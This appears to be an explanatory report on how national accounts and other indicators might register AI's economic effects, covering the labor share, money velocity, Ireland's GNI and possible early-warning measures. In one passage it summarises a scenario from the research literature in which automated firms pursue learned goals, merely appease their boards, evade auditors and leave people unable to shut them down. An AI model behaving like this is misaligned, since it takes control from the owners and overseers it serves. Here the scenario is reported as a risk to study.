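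Some economists blame AI for the falling labor share. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, told Scheid that companies were shifting toward capital by spending heavily on data centers, with the returns going mostly to shareholders. The returns matter more for the labor share than the spending does, because building a data center doesn't in itself lower the share. The share falls if the finished center earns large profits with few workers, or if its customers use it to replace their staff.

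### Studies that try to isolate AI

Comparing places or companies with more and less AI can separate AI's effect from causes that affect all of them. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, studied 273 regions from 2000 to 2017. They measured AI by each region's accumulated patents per worker in fields such as machine learning. They controlled for permanent differences between regions, changes common to all regions in a year, and factors such as productivity, equipment, research spending and other patents.

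"AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions" reports that the labor share falls by 0.5 to 1.6 percent for each doubling of AI innovation. It estimates that AI may have reduced the labor share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 52 percent. Patents for other digital technologies were associated with a higher labor share, so the decline does not seem to reflect new technology in general.

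Patents show where companies develop AI, which may not be where it replaces workers. A region whose AI company sells software abroad could have a lower labor share simply because the company is very profitable. Most regions also had little AI to study, and half had fewer than one patent per million workers. The data do not cover generative AI, so the estimates provide little evidence about its effect today.

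*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, a study of Chinese listed companies, links a 10-point rise in AI intensity, measured from the text of annual reports, to a labor share 2.3 percentage points higher. That increase is about 17 percent of the sample average, so the average is only about 14 percent. This is far below any national labor share, which suggests that the study divides pay by something closer to total sales than to value added. The labor share may also have been higher because the companies were hiring well-paid specialists to introduce AI. A comparison within companies would not include jobs lost at competitors.

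The clearest evidence of AI replacing workers comes from a small part of the labor market. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used payment records from an American expense platform to compare companies that had relied heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT with companies that had not. Between 2021 and 2025, the companies that had relied most on freelancers replaced each dollar of freelance work with about three cents of AI spending. Stevens warns against applying this result to the whole economy.

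Such savings can lower a company's labor share without changing its own staff or their pay. Suppose a company has value added of $100 million and pays its employees $60 million. If it replaces $10 million of freelance work with $0.3 million of AI and keeps the savings, its value added rises to $109.7 million and its labor share falls from 60 percent to about 55 percent.

### False alarms and missed alarms

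The effects researchers have found so far are small enough for ordinary revisions to hide. The first official estimate of the American labor share for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1 percent (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). By June, it had been revised to 53.7 percent, according to Crosby. That revision of 0.4 percentage points is larger than the whole effect that Minniti and colleagues attribute to AI in Europe.

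A record low is also weak evidence of anything new when a series has been falling for 25 years. Any further decline sets a record, whether the cause is AI, higher markups or a recovery in which prices rise faster than wages.

The labor share can also hide losses that affect only some workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. If such workers would normally earn 1 percent of all pay, a 19 percent loss of that pay would lower the national labor share by only about 0.1 percentage points, which higher pay for other workers could easily offset.

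AI can also change how labor income is divided among workers. In a later study of European regions, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) found that AI innovation reduced employers' spending on high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers by nearly 7 percent. The labor share counts both groups' pay together, so it would not change if one group gained exactly what the other lost.

The labor share can even rise while AI takes over the work, because it measures only how much of the income goes to workers. Suppose the accounting firm starts using the $1 million AI service to prepare all its returns but keeps its whole staff for another year, perhaps because it doesn't yet trust the AI. The firm still pays $7 million in wages and the AI supplier pays $0.1 million, out of the same $9 million of value added. The combined labor share rises from 78 to 79 percent, and it will fall only when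 the firm starts laying people off.

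## Money velocity and the "Ghost GDP" argument

The labor share measures how much of the income from production goes to workers, but not how much of it anyone spends. Workers tend to spend most of their pay, while wealthy owners save more. If AI moves income from workers to owners, shops and restaurants might lose customers even as GDP grows. A widely read essay from February 2026 called this "Ghost GDP" and named the velocity of money as a symptom.

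### What velocity measures and why it changes

Money velocity is nominal GDP, meaning GDP in current dollars, divided by the stock of money:

velocity = nominal GDP ÷ money stock

The usual American measure of money is M2, which covers cash, checking and savings accounts, small time deposits and retail money market funds. In the first quarter of 2026, nominal GDP ran at about $32 trillion a year and M2 averaged about $22.6 trillion. Velocity, the ratio of the two, was 1.41, as the St. Louis Fed's *Velocity of M2 Money Stock (M2V)* reports. On average, each dollar of M2 paid for final goods and services about 1.4 times a year.

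Economists calculate velocity by dividing GDP by the money stock, not by tracking how often dollars change hands, so a change in either GDP or the money stock moves it. M2 velocity peaked at about 2.2 in 1997 and fell to about 1.1 in 2020, the record low in GuruFocus' *Velocity of M2 Money Stock, United States*. It has since recovered only part of that decline.

Interest rates explain some of these movements. When rates are high, keeping money in a checking account means giving up interest, so people hold less money relative to what they spend, and velocity rises. When rates are near zero, velocity falls. Central banks can also lower velocity by buying bonds. If the Federal Reserve buys a $100 million bond from a pension fund, the fund has $100 million more in its bank account. The money stock has grown, but the purchase didn't involve any newly produced goods. Recessions also lower velocity,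 because people spend less and save more.

All of this happened at once in 2020. Interest rates fell to almost zero, and the Federal Reserve bought bonds on a huge scale. Lockdowns cut GDP while government payments and unspent income piled up in bank accounts. M2 grew by about a quarter within a year.

Even a change of definition can move velocity. In May 2020, the Federal Reserve added savings accounts to M1, a narrower measure of money. This made M1 much larger, so M1 velocity dropped sharply, although the new definition didn't change anyone's spending.

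### The Citrini Research memo

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional memo dated June 30, 2028. Citrini's founder, James Van Geelen, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it, according to Brady (2026). They call it a scenario, not a prediction.

In the memo, companies begin replacing office workers with AI in early 2026. Profits and share prices rise, nominal GDP grows at mid-to-high single-digit rates, and productivity grows faster than at any time since the 1950s. Laid-off workers take worse jobs and cut their spending. One, a product manager who used to earn $180,000 a year, now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales and replace more of their staff with AI to protect their profits.

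Well-paid workers live on their savings for two or three quarters, so the problem shows up late in the spending data. By the second quarter of 2027, the economy is in recession. A year later, unemployment is 10.2 percent, and labor's share of GDP has dropped from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent.

In the memo, "Ghost GDP" means output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. The workers spent their pay on meals, clothes and vacations, but machines buy nothing for themselves, so in the memo's account the velocity of money "flatlined".

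The memo helped set off a fall in share prices the next day, when IBM lost about 13 percent, according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026). Parts of the early stage of the memo's scenario resemble what has happened since. Nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA, and the official labor share is at a record low. But consumers have not pulled back. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) credited consumers and AI investment for that quarter's strength.

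Flat velocity would not be a sign of trouble anyway, because it means only that nominal GDP and the money stock are growing at the same rate. Velocity rose only from 1.39 to 1.41 in the year to the first quarter of 2026. It has probably changed little since then, as the money stock was growing by 5.7 percent a year in the autumn, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Money Supply Is Growing at Its Fastest Pace Since May 2022* (2026).

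### Whether output can be in GDP without circulating

Taken literally, Ghost GDP is almost impossible. Nearly everything in GDP is there because somebody bought it or a business added it to its inventories. A few entries involve no sale, such as software a company writes for its own use. But statisticians value that software at what it cost to produce, so cheap AI work adds little to its measured value.

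If clients pay for the North Dakota cluster's work, their money has circulated, and the income goes to the cluster's owners, lenders, suppliers and staff. If nobody pays for the work, GDP mostly leaves it out.

The same is true of the accounting firm that replaced its staff and kept its fees at $10 million. The money goes to different people, but households pay the same amount. If this small economy has a money stock of $7 million, velocity is 10 ÷ 7, or 1.43, in both years.

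By the same formula, if nominal GDP grows by 7 percent in a year, velocity can fall only if the money stock grows by more than 7 percent. For velocity to fall by 10 percent, banks or the Federal Reserve would have to expand the money stock by about 19 percent, more than three times its recent pace.

Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, made a similar objection in a reply to the memo. If real GDP rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so output cannot grow while total demand for it collapses. Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but the firm points out that they do not have "zero spending velocity", because profits can be reinvested, distributed, taxed or spent.

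In Citadel's view, a lasting fall in demand would require rapid adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labor, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing. It gives reasons to doubt several of these conditions. For example, it expects rapid automation to raise the price of computing, and if that made people cheaper than AI for some tasks, companies would not replace them in those tasks.

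Citadel's accounting is right, and it rules out growing output that nobody buys. But it is consistent with the memo's order of events, in which GDP grows strongly in 2026 and shrinks in 2027. If people spend less and nobody else spends more, businesses sell and produce less, so GDP falls along with demand.

### When income moves to people who spend less

The argument makes more sense as a claim about saving. Suppose AI moves $100 of income from workers, who spend 90 percent of what they receive, to owners, who spend 40 percent. Workers spend $90 less and owners spend $40 more, so consumption falls by $50. GDP stays the same only if investment or some other spending rises by $50.

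The table applies this shift to an economy with a GDP of $1,000. At first, workers receive $600 and consume $540, while owners receive $400 and consume $160, so total consumption is $700. The other $300 of GDP is investment and other spending.

| Case | Consumption | Investment and other spending | GDP | Money stock | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 700 | 1.43 |
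| Owners invest the $50 in domestic data centers | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | 700 | 1.43 |
| Government taxes owners $100 and pays it to workers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 700 | 1.43 |
| Nobody spends the $50: first effect | 650 | 300 | 950 | 700 | 1.36 |
| Nobody spends the $50: eventual effect | 557 | 300 | 857 | 700 | 1.22 |
| Federal Reserve adds $100 of money, and others borrow and spend $50 more | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 |

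If nobody spends the $50, GDP first falls to $950. Lower sales mean lower incomes, so people cut their spending again. If prices, interest rates and investment do not change, GDP settles at $857, a fall of 14 percent. Labor's share of income drops only from 60 to 50 percent in this example, so a slump does not require the near-total replacement of workers that Citadel describes. But Citadel is right that a slump occurs only if other spending does not make up for the loss.

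Velocity is 1.43 whether consumers buy $700 of goods or buy $650 and owners spend the rest on building data centers. Nominal GDP includes both consumer spending and data center construction, so velocity cannot show a shift from one to the other. Columbia Business School suggests reading GDP alongside real consumption per person and real wages, which a boom in capital spending cannot raise by itself.

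In the last row, velocity falls while GDP holds steady, which is what Ghost GDP seems to describe. Owners leave their extra savings in the bank, and the Federal Reserve responds by buying bonds and lowering interest rates until other people borrow and spend more. But a fall in velocity alone would not show that AI was the cause, because velocity would also fall if the Federal Reserve bought bonds for unrelated reasons, as it did after the 2008 financial crisis.

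The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much other spending would have to replace lost consumption in an actual economy. Each percentage point of GDP that moves from workers to owners lowers consumption by half a point, or about $165 billion in an economy of $33 trillion. The memo's fall in the labor share from 56 to 46 percent would lower consumption by about $1.65 trillion a year. In February, Citadel put AI investment at $650 billion a year. For AI investment alone to fill the gap, it would have to rise to about three and a half times that level, and by more if much of the equipment were imported, since imported servers add nothing to GDP.

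Owners might not want to invest that much. In *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, the investment firm Carson Group asks why owners would keep buying machines if many people were out of work and could not afford what the machines made. It expects them to cut back, which would slow the economy. This is a good objection to the idea that profits always return as investment, although owners could keep building for some time if they expected other businesses to buy the output.

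Citrini Research argues that spending by companies that use AI would not fill the gap either. In one of its examples, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that workers lose, half goes to AI suppliers and half to the company's profit. If all $30 million ends up with owners, consumption falls by $15 million, assuming workers would spend 90 percent of it and owners spend 40 percent. The extra $15 million spent on AI does not offset this fall, because AI services bought as a running cost are an intermediate input rather than final spending. Only new investment, consumption or exports would offset it.

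The pace of this change also matters because governments and investors need time to respond. The University of Chicago's Anil Kashyap thinks the pace of AI adoption by large organizations in the memo is far too fast to be plausible, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* (2026).

If the accounting firm cuts its fees to $6 million and its clients save the difference, nominal GDP falls by $4 million and velocity drops from 1.43 to 0.86, but real GDP stays the same. Velocity can therefore fall sharply because AI has made something much cheaper, even if production has not fallen.

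### Making velocity depend on the labor share

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turns the memo's argument into a formula in which velocity falls whenever the labor share does. The paper is a stress test of what rapid AI adoption could do, not a forecast. Leaving out government transfers, the formula is

V = V₀ × [c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s)]

where s is the labor share, c is the part of labor income that workers spend, and V₀ is a constant. Owners spend the fraction 1 − c of their income, so if workers spend 90 percent, owners spend only 10 percent. A fall in the labor share from 60 to 50 percent then lowers the bracket from 0.58 to 0.50, and velocity falls by 14 percent.

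The result depends on the assumption that velocity is proportional to consumption divided by GDP. Chen first defines velocity in the usual way, as nominal GDP divided by money, but this later formula leaves out investment. In the table above, velocity did not change when owners spent the missing $50 on data centers, but under Chen's formula it would have fallen.

Chen defines Ghost GDP as the growth of real output minus the growth of labor income. If output grows by 3 percent and inflation-adjusted labor income grows by 1 percent, Ghost GDP is 2 percentage points. The labor share falls by about 2 percent, so this version of Ghost GDP is another measure of the labor share's decline.

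Chen cites the fall in M2 velocity from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025 and calls it consistent with income moving from workers to owners. The timing and size do not fit well. Consumer spending rose from about 65 percent of American GDP in 1997 to about 68 percent in 2025, although the argument requires it to shrink. Since 2020, velocity has risen by more than a quarter while the labor share has fallen to a record low. Under Chen's formula, a fall in the labor share from 62 to 54 percent would lower velocity by only about 11 percent, even if workers spent 90 percent of their income. The actual drop was 36 percent. Low interest rates and bond purchases are a better explanation.

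The paper's case about consumption is stronger than its case about velocity. Chen estimates that the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI might take over. If their incomes fell by 10 percent and they cut spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by 4.7 to 6.5 percent. Mortgage payments would add to the strain because they don't fall with wages and prices.

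But well-paid workers save more than others. If the workers who lost the $100 had been spending 70 percent of it, consumption would fall by $30 instead of $50. Many of them also own shares, so some of their lost pay might come back as dividends. On the other hand, workers who kept their jobs might save more for fear of losing them, as they do in Citrini's memo.

### Payments between AI agents

AI agents could make a huge number of payments to one another without changing the velocity of money. The St. Louis Fed's *Money Velocity* defines it as the number of times a dollar buys final goods and services included in GDP. Payments for intermediate inputs, shares and secondhand goods do not count.

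Suppose the accounting firm's AI supplier splits into five companies, each run by an AI agent. The accounting firm pays the first company $1 million. The first keeps $0.2 million and pays the second $0.8 million to check documents, the second keeps $0.2 million and pays the third $0.6 million, and so on. Payments for AI services rise from $1 million to $3 million. Each company's value added is $0.2 million, so together they still contribute $1 million to GDP, and velocity does not change.

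An older measure, transactions velocity, divides all transactions, not just final purchases, by the money stock. In this example, payments for goods and services rise from $12 million to $14 million with a money stock of $7 million, so transactions velocity rises from 1.71 to 2. Payments between agents would affect this measure, but so would companies merging or splitting up for reasons unrelated to AI.

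Data from payment companies would have similar problems. If a household's agent buys groceries with the household's card, the payment looks like any other grocery purchase, and it belongs in consumption because a person eats the food. If two agents inside one company trade computing time, the trade may appear only in the company's records, with no payment. Agents at different companies might make a million tiny purchases from each other and settle the balance with a single transfer at the end of the day. To count what agents do, payment networks would have to label the transactions that agents start and record what each payment was for.

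In Citrini's memo, agents avoid card fees of 2 to 3 percent by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Many stablecoin transfers appear on public ledgers, but the ledgers list accounts and amounts without naming the owners, and one company can control thousands of accounts. A large rise in transfers could therefore come from agents buying services, traders moving funds or a company shifting money between its own accounts.

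Chen puts stablecoin settlement at about $390 billion in 2025, compared with more than $10 trillion of card payments worldwide. Converting ordinary money into stablecoins and back can cost 0.5 to 1.5 percent, which offsets part of the saving on card fees. Buyers also have less protection against fraud.

If people and businesses started using stablecoins for a large share of final purchases, velocity could rise, because GDP would include the purchases but M2 does not include the stablecoins used to buy them.

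## Who receives and uses the output

Some tables in the national accounts come closer to showing whom production serves than velocity or GDP, which don't distinguish meals for households from data centers for companies. The spending table gives household consumption as a share of GDP. Gross national income (GNI) is GDP plus the income residents receive from abroad, minus the income foreigners receive from production at home. Distributional accounts show how income is divided among households, from poorest to richest.

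### How ownership changes the figures

In the earlier example, GDP is $1,000, workers spend 90 percent of their $600 in pay, and owners spend 40 percent of their $400 in profit. Suppose the owners are the richest tenth of households, and AI then takes over most production, so pay falls to $100 and profit rises to $900. The effect on each table depends on who owns the businesses.

| Owners of the businesses | Household consumption, share of GDP | GNI, share of GDP | Richest tenth's share of household income |
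|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: the richest tenth | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| With AI: all households equally | 70% | 100% | 10% |
| With AI: the richest tenth | 45% | 100% | 90% |
| With AI: foreigners | 9% | 10% | 10% |

*The example leaves out taxes and depreciation and assumes that workers all earn the same. If all households own the businesses equally, they spend 70 percent of their income.*

If ownership is wide, these tables don't show that people no longer matter as workers. If it is narrow, consumption falls and the richest tenth's share of income rises, but GNI stays the same because the owners live in the country. If foreigners own everything, GNI drops by 90 percent. Income then looks as evenly distributed as under wide ownership, because the income residents still have is small but evenly spread.

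Measured household consumption can also fall when living standards have not. If the government taxed AI profits and used the money to provide free health care, households would spend less on doctors without seeing them less often. The international standard has a second measure, called actual consumption, which adds services such as health care and education that households receive from the government. The UN Statistics Division's *Use of income accounts*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, calls it a better indicator of living standards than household spending.

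The results of distributional accounts depend on which income they divide. BEA's version divides personal income, which leaves out profits that companies keep. If the owners in the narrow case left all $900 in their companies, the richest people in the country would appear to have no income. Some economists instead divide all of national income and assign retained profits to shareholders. They must make assumptions about income that doesn't appear on tax returns, and their estimates of the richest 1 percent's share of American pretax income range from about 14 to 20 percent. A rise as large as the one in the table would be obvious under any method that included retained profits, but a change of one or two percentage points might not be.

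### Ireland's 26 percent growth

Ireland is the best-known case of GDP diverging from residents' income. Its GDP grew by 26.3 percent in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Ireland’s Economic Growth Figures* (2016). Household consumption grew by only 4.5 percent and employment by 2.6 percent.

Khder, Montornès and Ragache (2020), in *Irish GDP Growth in 2015*, trace the jump to a few multinationals that moved about €300 billion of existing assets, mostly intangible ones such as patents and software, into their Irish companies. Irish tax rules encouraged this. From 2015, a company could deduct the cost of such assets from all the income the assets earned, which could reduce the tax on that income to zero.

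Moving the assets raised GDP because the Irish companies now owned the goods that factories abroad made with them. Suppose an Irish company owns the design of a phone. It buys $150 of parts, pays a Chinese factory $50 to assemble them, and sells the phone in Germany for $500. The phone never enters Ireland, but the Irish company owns it until the sale, so statisticians record an Irish export of $500. They subtract the parts and assembly and credit Ireland with $300 of value added. Exports of goods that Irish companies had processed abroad rose by €60 billion in 2015. The move itself added nothing to GDP directly, because nobody had produced the assets that year.

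| € billion, current prices | 2014 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 195.3 | 262.5 | +67.2 |
| GNI | 164.9 | 201.7 | +36.8 |
| Consumption by households and government | 114.9 | 119.2 | +4.3 |
| Depreciation | 28.8 | 56.5 | +27.7 |

*From Khder and colleagues.*

Consumption fell from 59 to 45 percent of GDP, even though people and the government were consuming more than before.

GNI should have excluded the foreign owners' profits, but it still rose by €37 billion, mainly because of depreciation. If a foreign-owned patent earns €100 in a year and loses €60 in value, only €40 counts as the foreign owner's income. The other €60 stays in Irish GNI, although no resident receives it.

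The CSO asked a group of officials, economists and business and union representatives for a better measure. The group's report (Economic Statistics Review Group, 2016) recommended modified GNI, which leaves out depreciation that foreign owners bear. It also leaves out the retained profits of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland while their shareholders stayed abroad. Ordinary GNI counts those profits as Irish until the companies pay them out as dividends.

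The first estimate of modified GNI, for 2016, was €189 billion, compared with GDP of €276 billion, according to The Irish Times' *CSO acknowledges problems with headline indicators*. The gap has since widened, and CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results* gives the figures for 2025.

| Ireland, 2025 | € billion |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602 |
| GNI | 430 |
| Minus depreciation on research and intellectual property | 69 |
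| Minus income of companies that moved their headquarters | 16 |
| Minus depreciation on leased aircraft | 10 |
| **Modified GNI** | **334** |

*Figures do not add exactly because of rounding.*

In 2025, Ireland's modified GNI was 55 percent of its GDP. GDP grew by 8.0 percent that year, while modified GNI grew by 4.7 percent and household spending by 2.6 percent, according to the CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025*. In 2024, Ireland's GDP per person was 121 percent above the European Union average, but its actual consumption per person, a measure of living standards, was equal to the average, according to Eurostat's *GDP per capita, consumption per capita and price level indices* (2026).

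Economists disagree about whether the 2015 figure was wrong. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) defends the figure, arguing that GDP would have risen just as much if an independent Irish company had bought and used the assets. It also argues that a full correction is impossible, because statisticians would have to invent prices for transfers inside multinationals all over the world. Khder and colleagues want new international rules that assign income from intellectual property on economic grounds. Both positions are compatible with modified GNI, which leaves GDP unchanged and measures something different.

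### How far the Irish case applies to AI

An AI model is also an intangible asset, which a company can own in one country, run in another and sell access to in a third. The problem with depreciation could be worse for AI because chips lose their value quickly. Suppose the accounting firm's AI supplier is foreign-owned but operates in the firm's country. Each year it has value added of $1 million, pays $0.1 million in wages and loses $0.5 million as its chips wear out. Ignoring taxes, it contributes $1 million to GDP and $0.6 million to GNI, but residents receive only the $0.1 million in wages.

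Net national income, which is GNI minus all depreciation, gives the right answer of $0.1 million. Countries can already calculate it under the international rules, so they would not need a special measure like Ireland's to correct for foreign-owned chips. However, net national income would still count the retained profits of companies that had moved only their headquarters.

The Irish case provides little evidence about machines replacing people, because workers abroad still made the phones and medicines, and Irish employment rose. It also depended on Ireland being small. An increase of €67 billion was a third of Irish GDP, but would have been about 0.4 percent of American GDP. GDP and GNI differ only when owners and production are in different countries, so for the world as a whole they are equal by definition, no matter how much of the work AI does or how few people own it.

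### Production that serves only further production

In all these cases, the output still goes to people somewhere. The accounts have more trouble with production that only makes more production possible.

Under the SNA, companies other than central banks have no final consumption. When a household rents $300 of computing for a hobby, statisticians record $300 of consumption. Suppose an AI company rents the same computing for a project that its AI system chose and no customer wanted. GDP doesn't change if statisticians treat the rent as a running cost, but it rises by $300 if they treat the project as research. Neither entry shows that the project served no human purpose.

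In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) imagine a whole economy of this kind, which they call a "production web". In their story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and it gradually takes over the managers' jobs. Automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with each other, so companies that keep people in charge lose business. Eventually, automated businesses in mining and materials, construction, power, freight and robot manufacturing can get everything they need from one another.

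At first, the web also sells cheap goods to people, and living standards improve almost everywhere. Its companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that their software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Later, less and less of the output benefits people, and farmland and drinking water run short. By then, people depend on the web for basic needs and can't easily shut it down. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar end point, in which almost all economic activity goes to AI operations such as calculations that people neither understand nor care about.

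GDP would leave out part of the production in a web of companies that sell to each other. Suppose a power company sells $100 million of electricity to a robot maker, which sells the power company $100 million of routine repairs. Each uses up what it buys, so both have zero value added. If the robot maker instead sells $100 million of new generators, statisticians count them as investment, and GDP is $100 million. If the generators only replace worn-out ones, net domestic product, which is GDP minus depreciation, is zero.

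A growing web would therefore appear in GDP mainly as investment. The next example starts with household consumption of $700 and other ordinary spending of $300, both growing 2 percent a year. The web starts with $20 of investment, which grows 30 percent a year and never produces anything for people.

| Year | Household consumption | Other spending | Web's investment | GDP | Consumption share | GDP growth that year |
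|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 20 | 1,020 | 69% | – |
| 5 | 773 | 331 | 74 | 1,178 | 66% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 853 | 366 | 276 | 1,495 | 57% | 6.2% |
| 15 | 942 | 404 | 1,024 | 2,370 | 40% | 12.5% |

In year 5, the figures look like a healthy investment boom. By year 15, the fall in consumption's share is obvious. An ordinary boom should eventually let people consume more, but in this example their consumption never grows faster than 2 percent a year. That difference takes time to appear. Owners who expect high returns may also choose to reinvest for many years before spending anything, which would produce the same figures.

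Distributional accounts could make the web look beneficial, because its companies would still have human shareholders. A table that assigned retained profits to those shareholders would show them getting richer every year. As long as shareholders can make a company pay dividends or sell its assets, they can redirect its output to their own use. Shareholders have that power today, which is a good reason to doubt that a closed web will form soon. Critch and Russell's story requires people to lose this control in practice, even if they keep the legal right to it.

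### Chinese investment and American data centers

Consumption's share of GDP can fall sharply without AI. In China, household consumption dropped from about 47 percent of GDP in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2010, while investment rose from about a third to nearly half. Wages grew more slowly than output, and savers earned little interest. Many families also saved heavily because they had little social insurance.

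People were nevertheless consuming much more. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year over that decade, to roughly 2.6 times its original size. If consumer prices rose at the same rate as other prices, household consumption nearly doubled even as its share fell by a quarter. Much of the investment also went into apartments, roads and subways that people use. The share has since recovered to around 40 percent, the same as in year 15 of the example. In Ireland, the CSO reports that households and the government together consumed €233 billion in 2025. That was also a little under 40 percent of GDP. A low share can therefore come from heavy saving, foreign ownership or a production web, and growth in consumption per person distinguishes these cases better than the share does.

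American figures do not yet show even the early stage of such a decline, since consumption's share of GDP was higher in 2025 than in 1997. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent, slightly faster than GDP. Wiseman reports that business investment grew by 12.7 percent. This was its fastest pace since 2020, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

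Imports help explain why the boom has not reduced consumption's share of GDP. Suppose a country consumes $700 and spends $300 on other things, all made at home. If its companies then spend another $50 on servers made at home, GDP rises to $1,050 and consumption's share falls from 70 to 67 percent. If they import the servers, GDP stays at $1,000 and the share stays at 70 percent. Dividing consumption by total domestic spending, including spending on imports, gives 67 percent in both cases, so that ratio is a better test for a country that imports much of its AI equipment.

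A change in the type of investment would not affect either ratio. If a company builds a $100 million data center instead of $100 million of apartments, total investment is the same, but fewer homes are built. Investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter and has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates, while Rainey says data centers crowded out home building. Baker adds that construction of business buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025.

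Much of the computing in today's data centers answers questions from people and businesses, so AI systems are far from producing only for each other. But Korinek and McKelvey assumed that about half of American AI computing goes into developing new models. Whether that half eventually serves people depends on what the new models do, which the investment figures don't measure.

The consumption share can also hold steady when most people aren't benefiting from the growth. Baker attributes the recent strength of consumption to gains in stock prices, which mostly go to richer households. The share would be the same if poorer households had done the extra spending.

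### Owners who no longer decide

Even if people own everything and consume most of the output, they may not be making the decisions. Suppose all households own the businesses in the first example equally, but AI systems decide what the businesses build, how much they pay in dividends and how investment funds vote the households' shares. Every figure in the table stays the same, as it did when the accounting firm's partners let an AI system run the firm.

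National accountants consider control when they assign assets to a country. Under the SNA, an asset's economic owner is whoever bears its risks and receives its rewards. The OECD accepted the Irish figures partly because decision-making appeared to have moved to Ireland. One piece of evidence was that the companies' senior managers lived there. Khder and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably establish who makes the decisions inside a multinational, and they point to signs that foreign companies kept ultimate control.

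These rules determine only which company or country controls an asset. If an AI system replaced the managers in Ireland, statisticians might need other evidence that the company belonged in the Irish accounts. Once they found it, they would record the same profits, exports and dividends as before, with no entry for the managers' loss of control.

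## Indicators that could give earlier warning

National accounts show changes in income and spending only after they happen, and they do not record who makes economic decisions. Researchers have proposed other measures that might give earlier warning that people are losing economic importance. A few already exist, but others need data that only companies have.

### What a warning indicator needs

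A warning indicator should move while governments still have time to respond, and it should rarely move for unrelated reasons. Someone has to be able to collect the data regularly. It should be hard for companies and governments to change the reading without changing the underlying activity. The indicator should also track at least one of people's four roles in the economy: worker, income recipient, buyer or decision-maker. Sales of AI chips fail this last test because they can rise sharply without anyone losing any of these roles.

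False alarms are a serious problem when the event being watched for is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a large shift to AI has begun, and an indicator would rise in 80 percent of such cases. If it also rises 20 percent of the time when nothing unusual is happening, a rise means the chance of a shift is only 31 percent. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the chance would be 64 percent. Waiting for a bigger rise before issuing a warning reduces false alarms but delays it.

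### Surveys of what people do at work

People's daily work may change before the number of jobs does. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a news organization with fewer reporters, where AI drafts routine articles and a small team of editors checks and refines them. The editors keep the same occupation code in official statistics, although their work is very different. Coyle and Poquiz therefore want labor surveys to ask people which tasks they do, how long the tasks take and what technology they use.

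Such a survey could give a warning when the labor share does not. In the example where the accounting firm used AI to prepare all its tax returns but kept its staff for another year, the labor share rose slightly. Suppose the staff used to spend 70 percent of their time preparing returns and 10 percent checking them. In the year before the layoffs, they might report spending 5 percent of their time preparing returns and 50 percent checking them.

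The same survey answers could come from a firm where AI frees accountants to serve more clients and nobody loses a job. Surveying the same people again would show whether those whose tasks had changed went on to lose their jobs. Coyle and Poquiz consider existing time-use surveys too infrequent and too coarse. The American survey records how long people work but not which tasks they do.

Agencies ask businesses whether they use AI. In late 2025, 18 percent of American companies said they did, according to Census Bureau data cited in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached about a quarter.

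Adoption figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does. Korinek and his co-authors estimate that in mid-2026, AI was relevant to tasks that made up 14 percent of the economy's work, but that people used it only about one in ten times they did those tasks. AI therefore played a part in about 1.4 percent of all work. The adoption figure could reach 100 percent even if every company used AI only a little, or it could level off while use inside companies rose sharply.

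### What AI companies' own records show

AI companies can see almost immediately how people use their systems. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic compiles from conversations with its model Claude, distinguishes users who hand over a whole task from those who work through it with the model. According to Korinek and colleagues' summary of 2025 data, about half the use on Claude's website looks like automation, compared with about three-quarters of the use through software that businesses connect to Claude.

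A related measure estimates the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude at work, counting assistance at half weight. It averages 22 percent in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and 1 percent in all others.

Anthropic's records of Claude use are early and detailed, but they cover only its own customers. If a large accounting firm switched from Claude to a rival model, Anthropic would record less automation even if the firm automated just as much work as before. A request for a poem nobody would have paid for also counts as a delegated task. Anthropic chooses what to publish and has a commercial interest in how useful or threatening its product looks.

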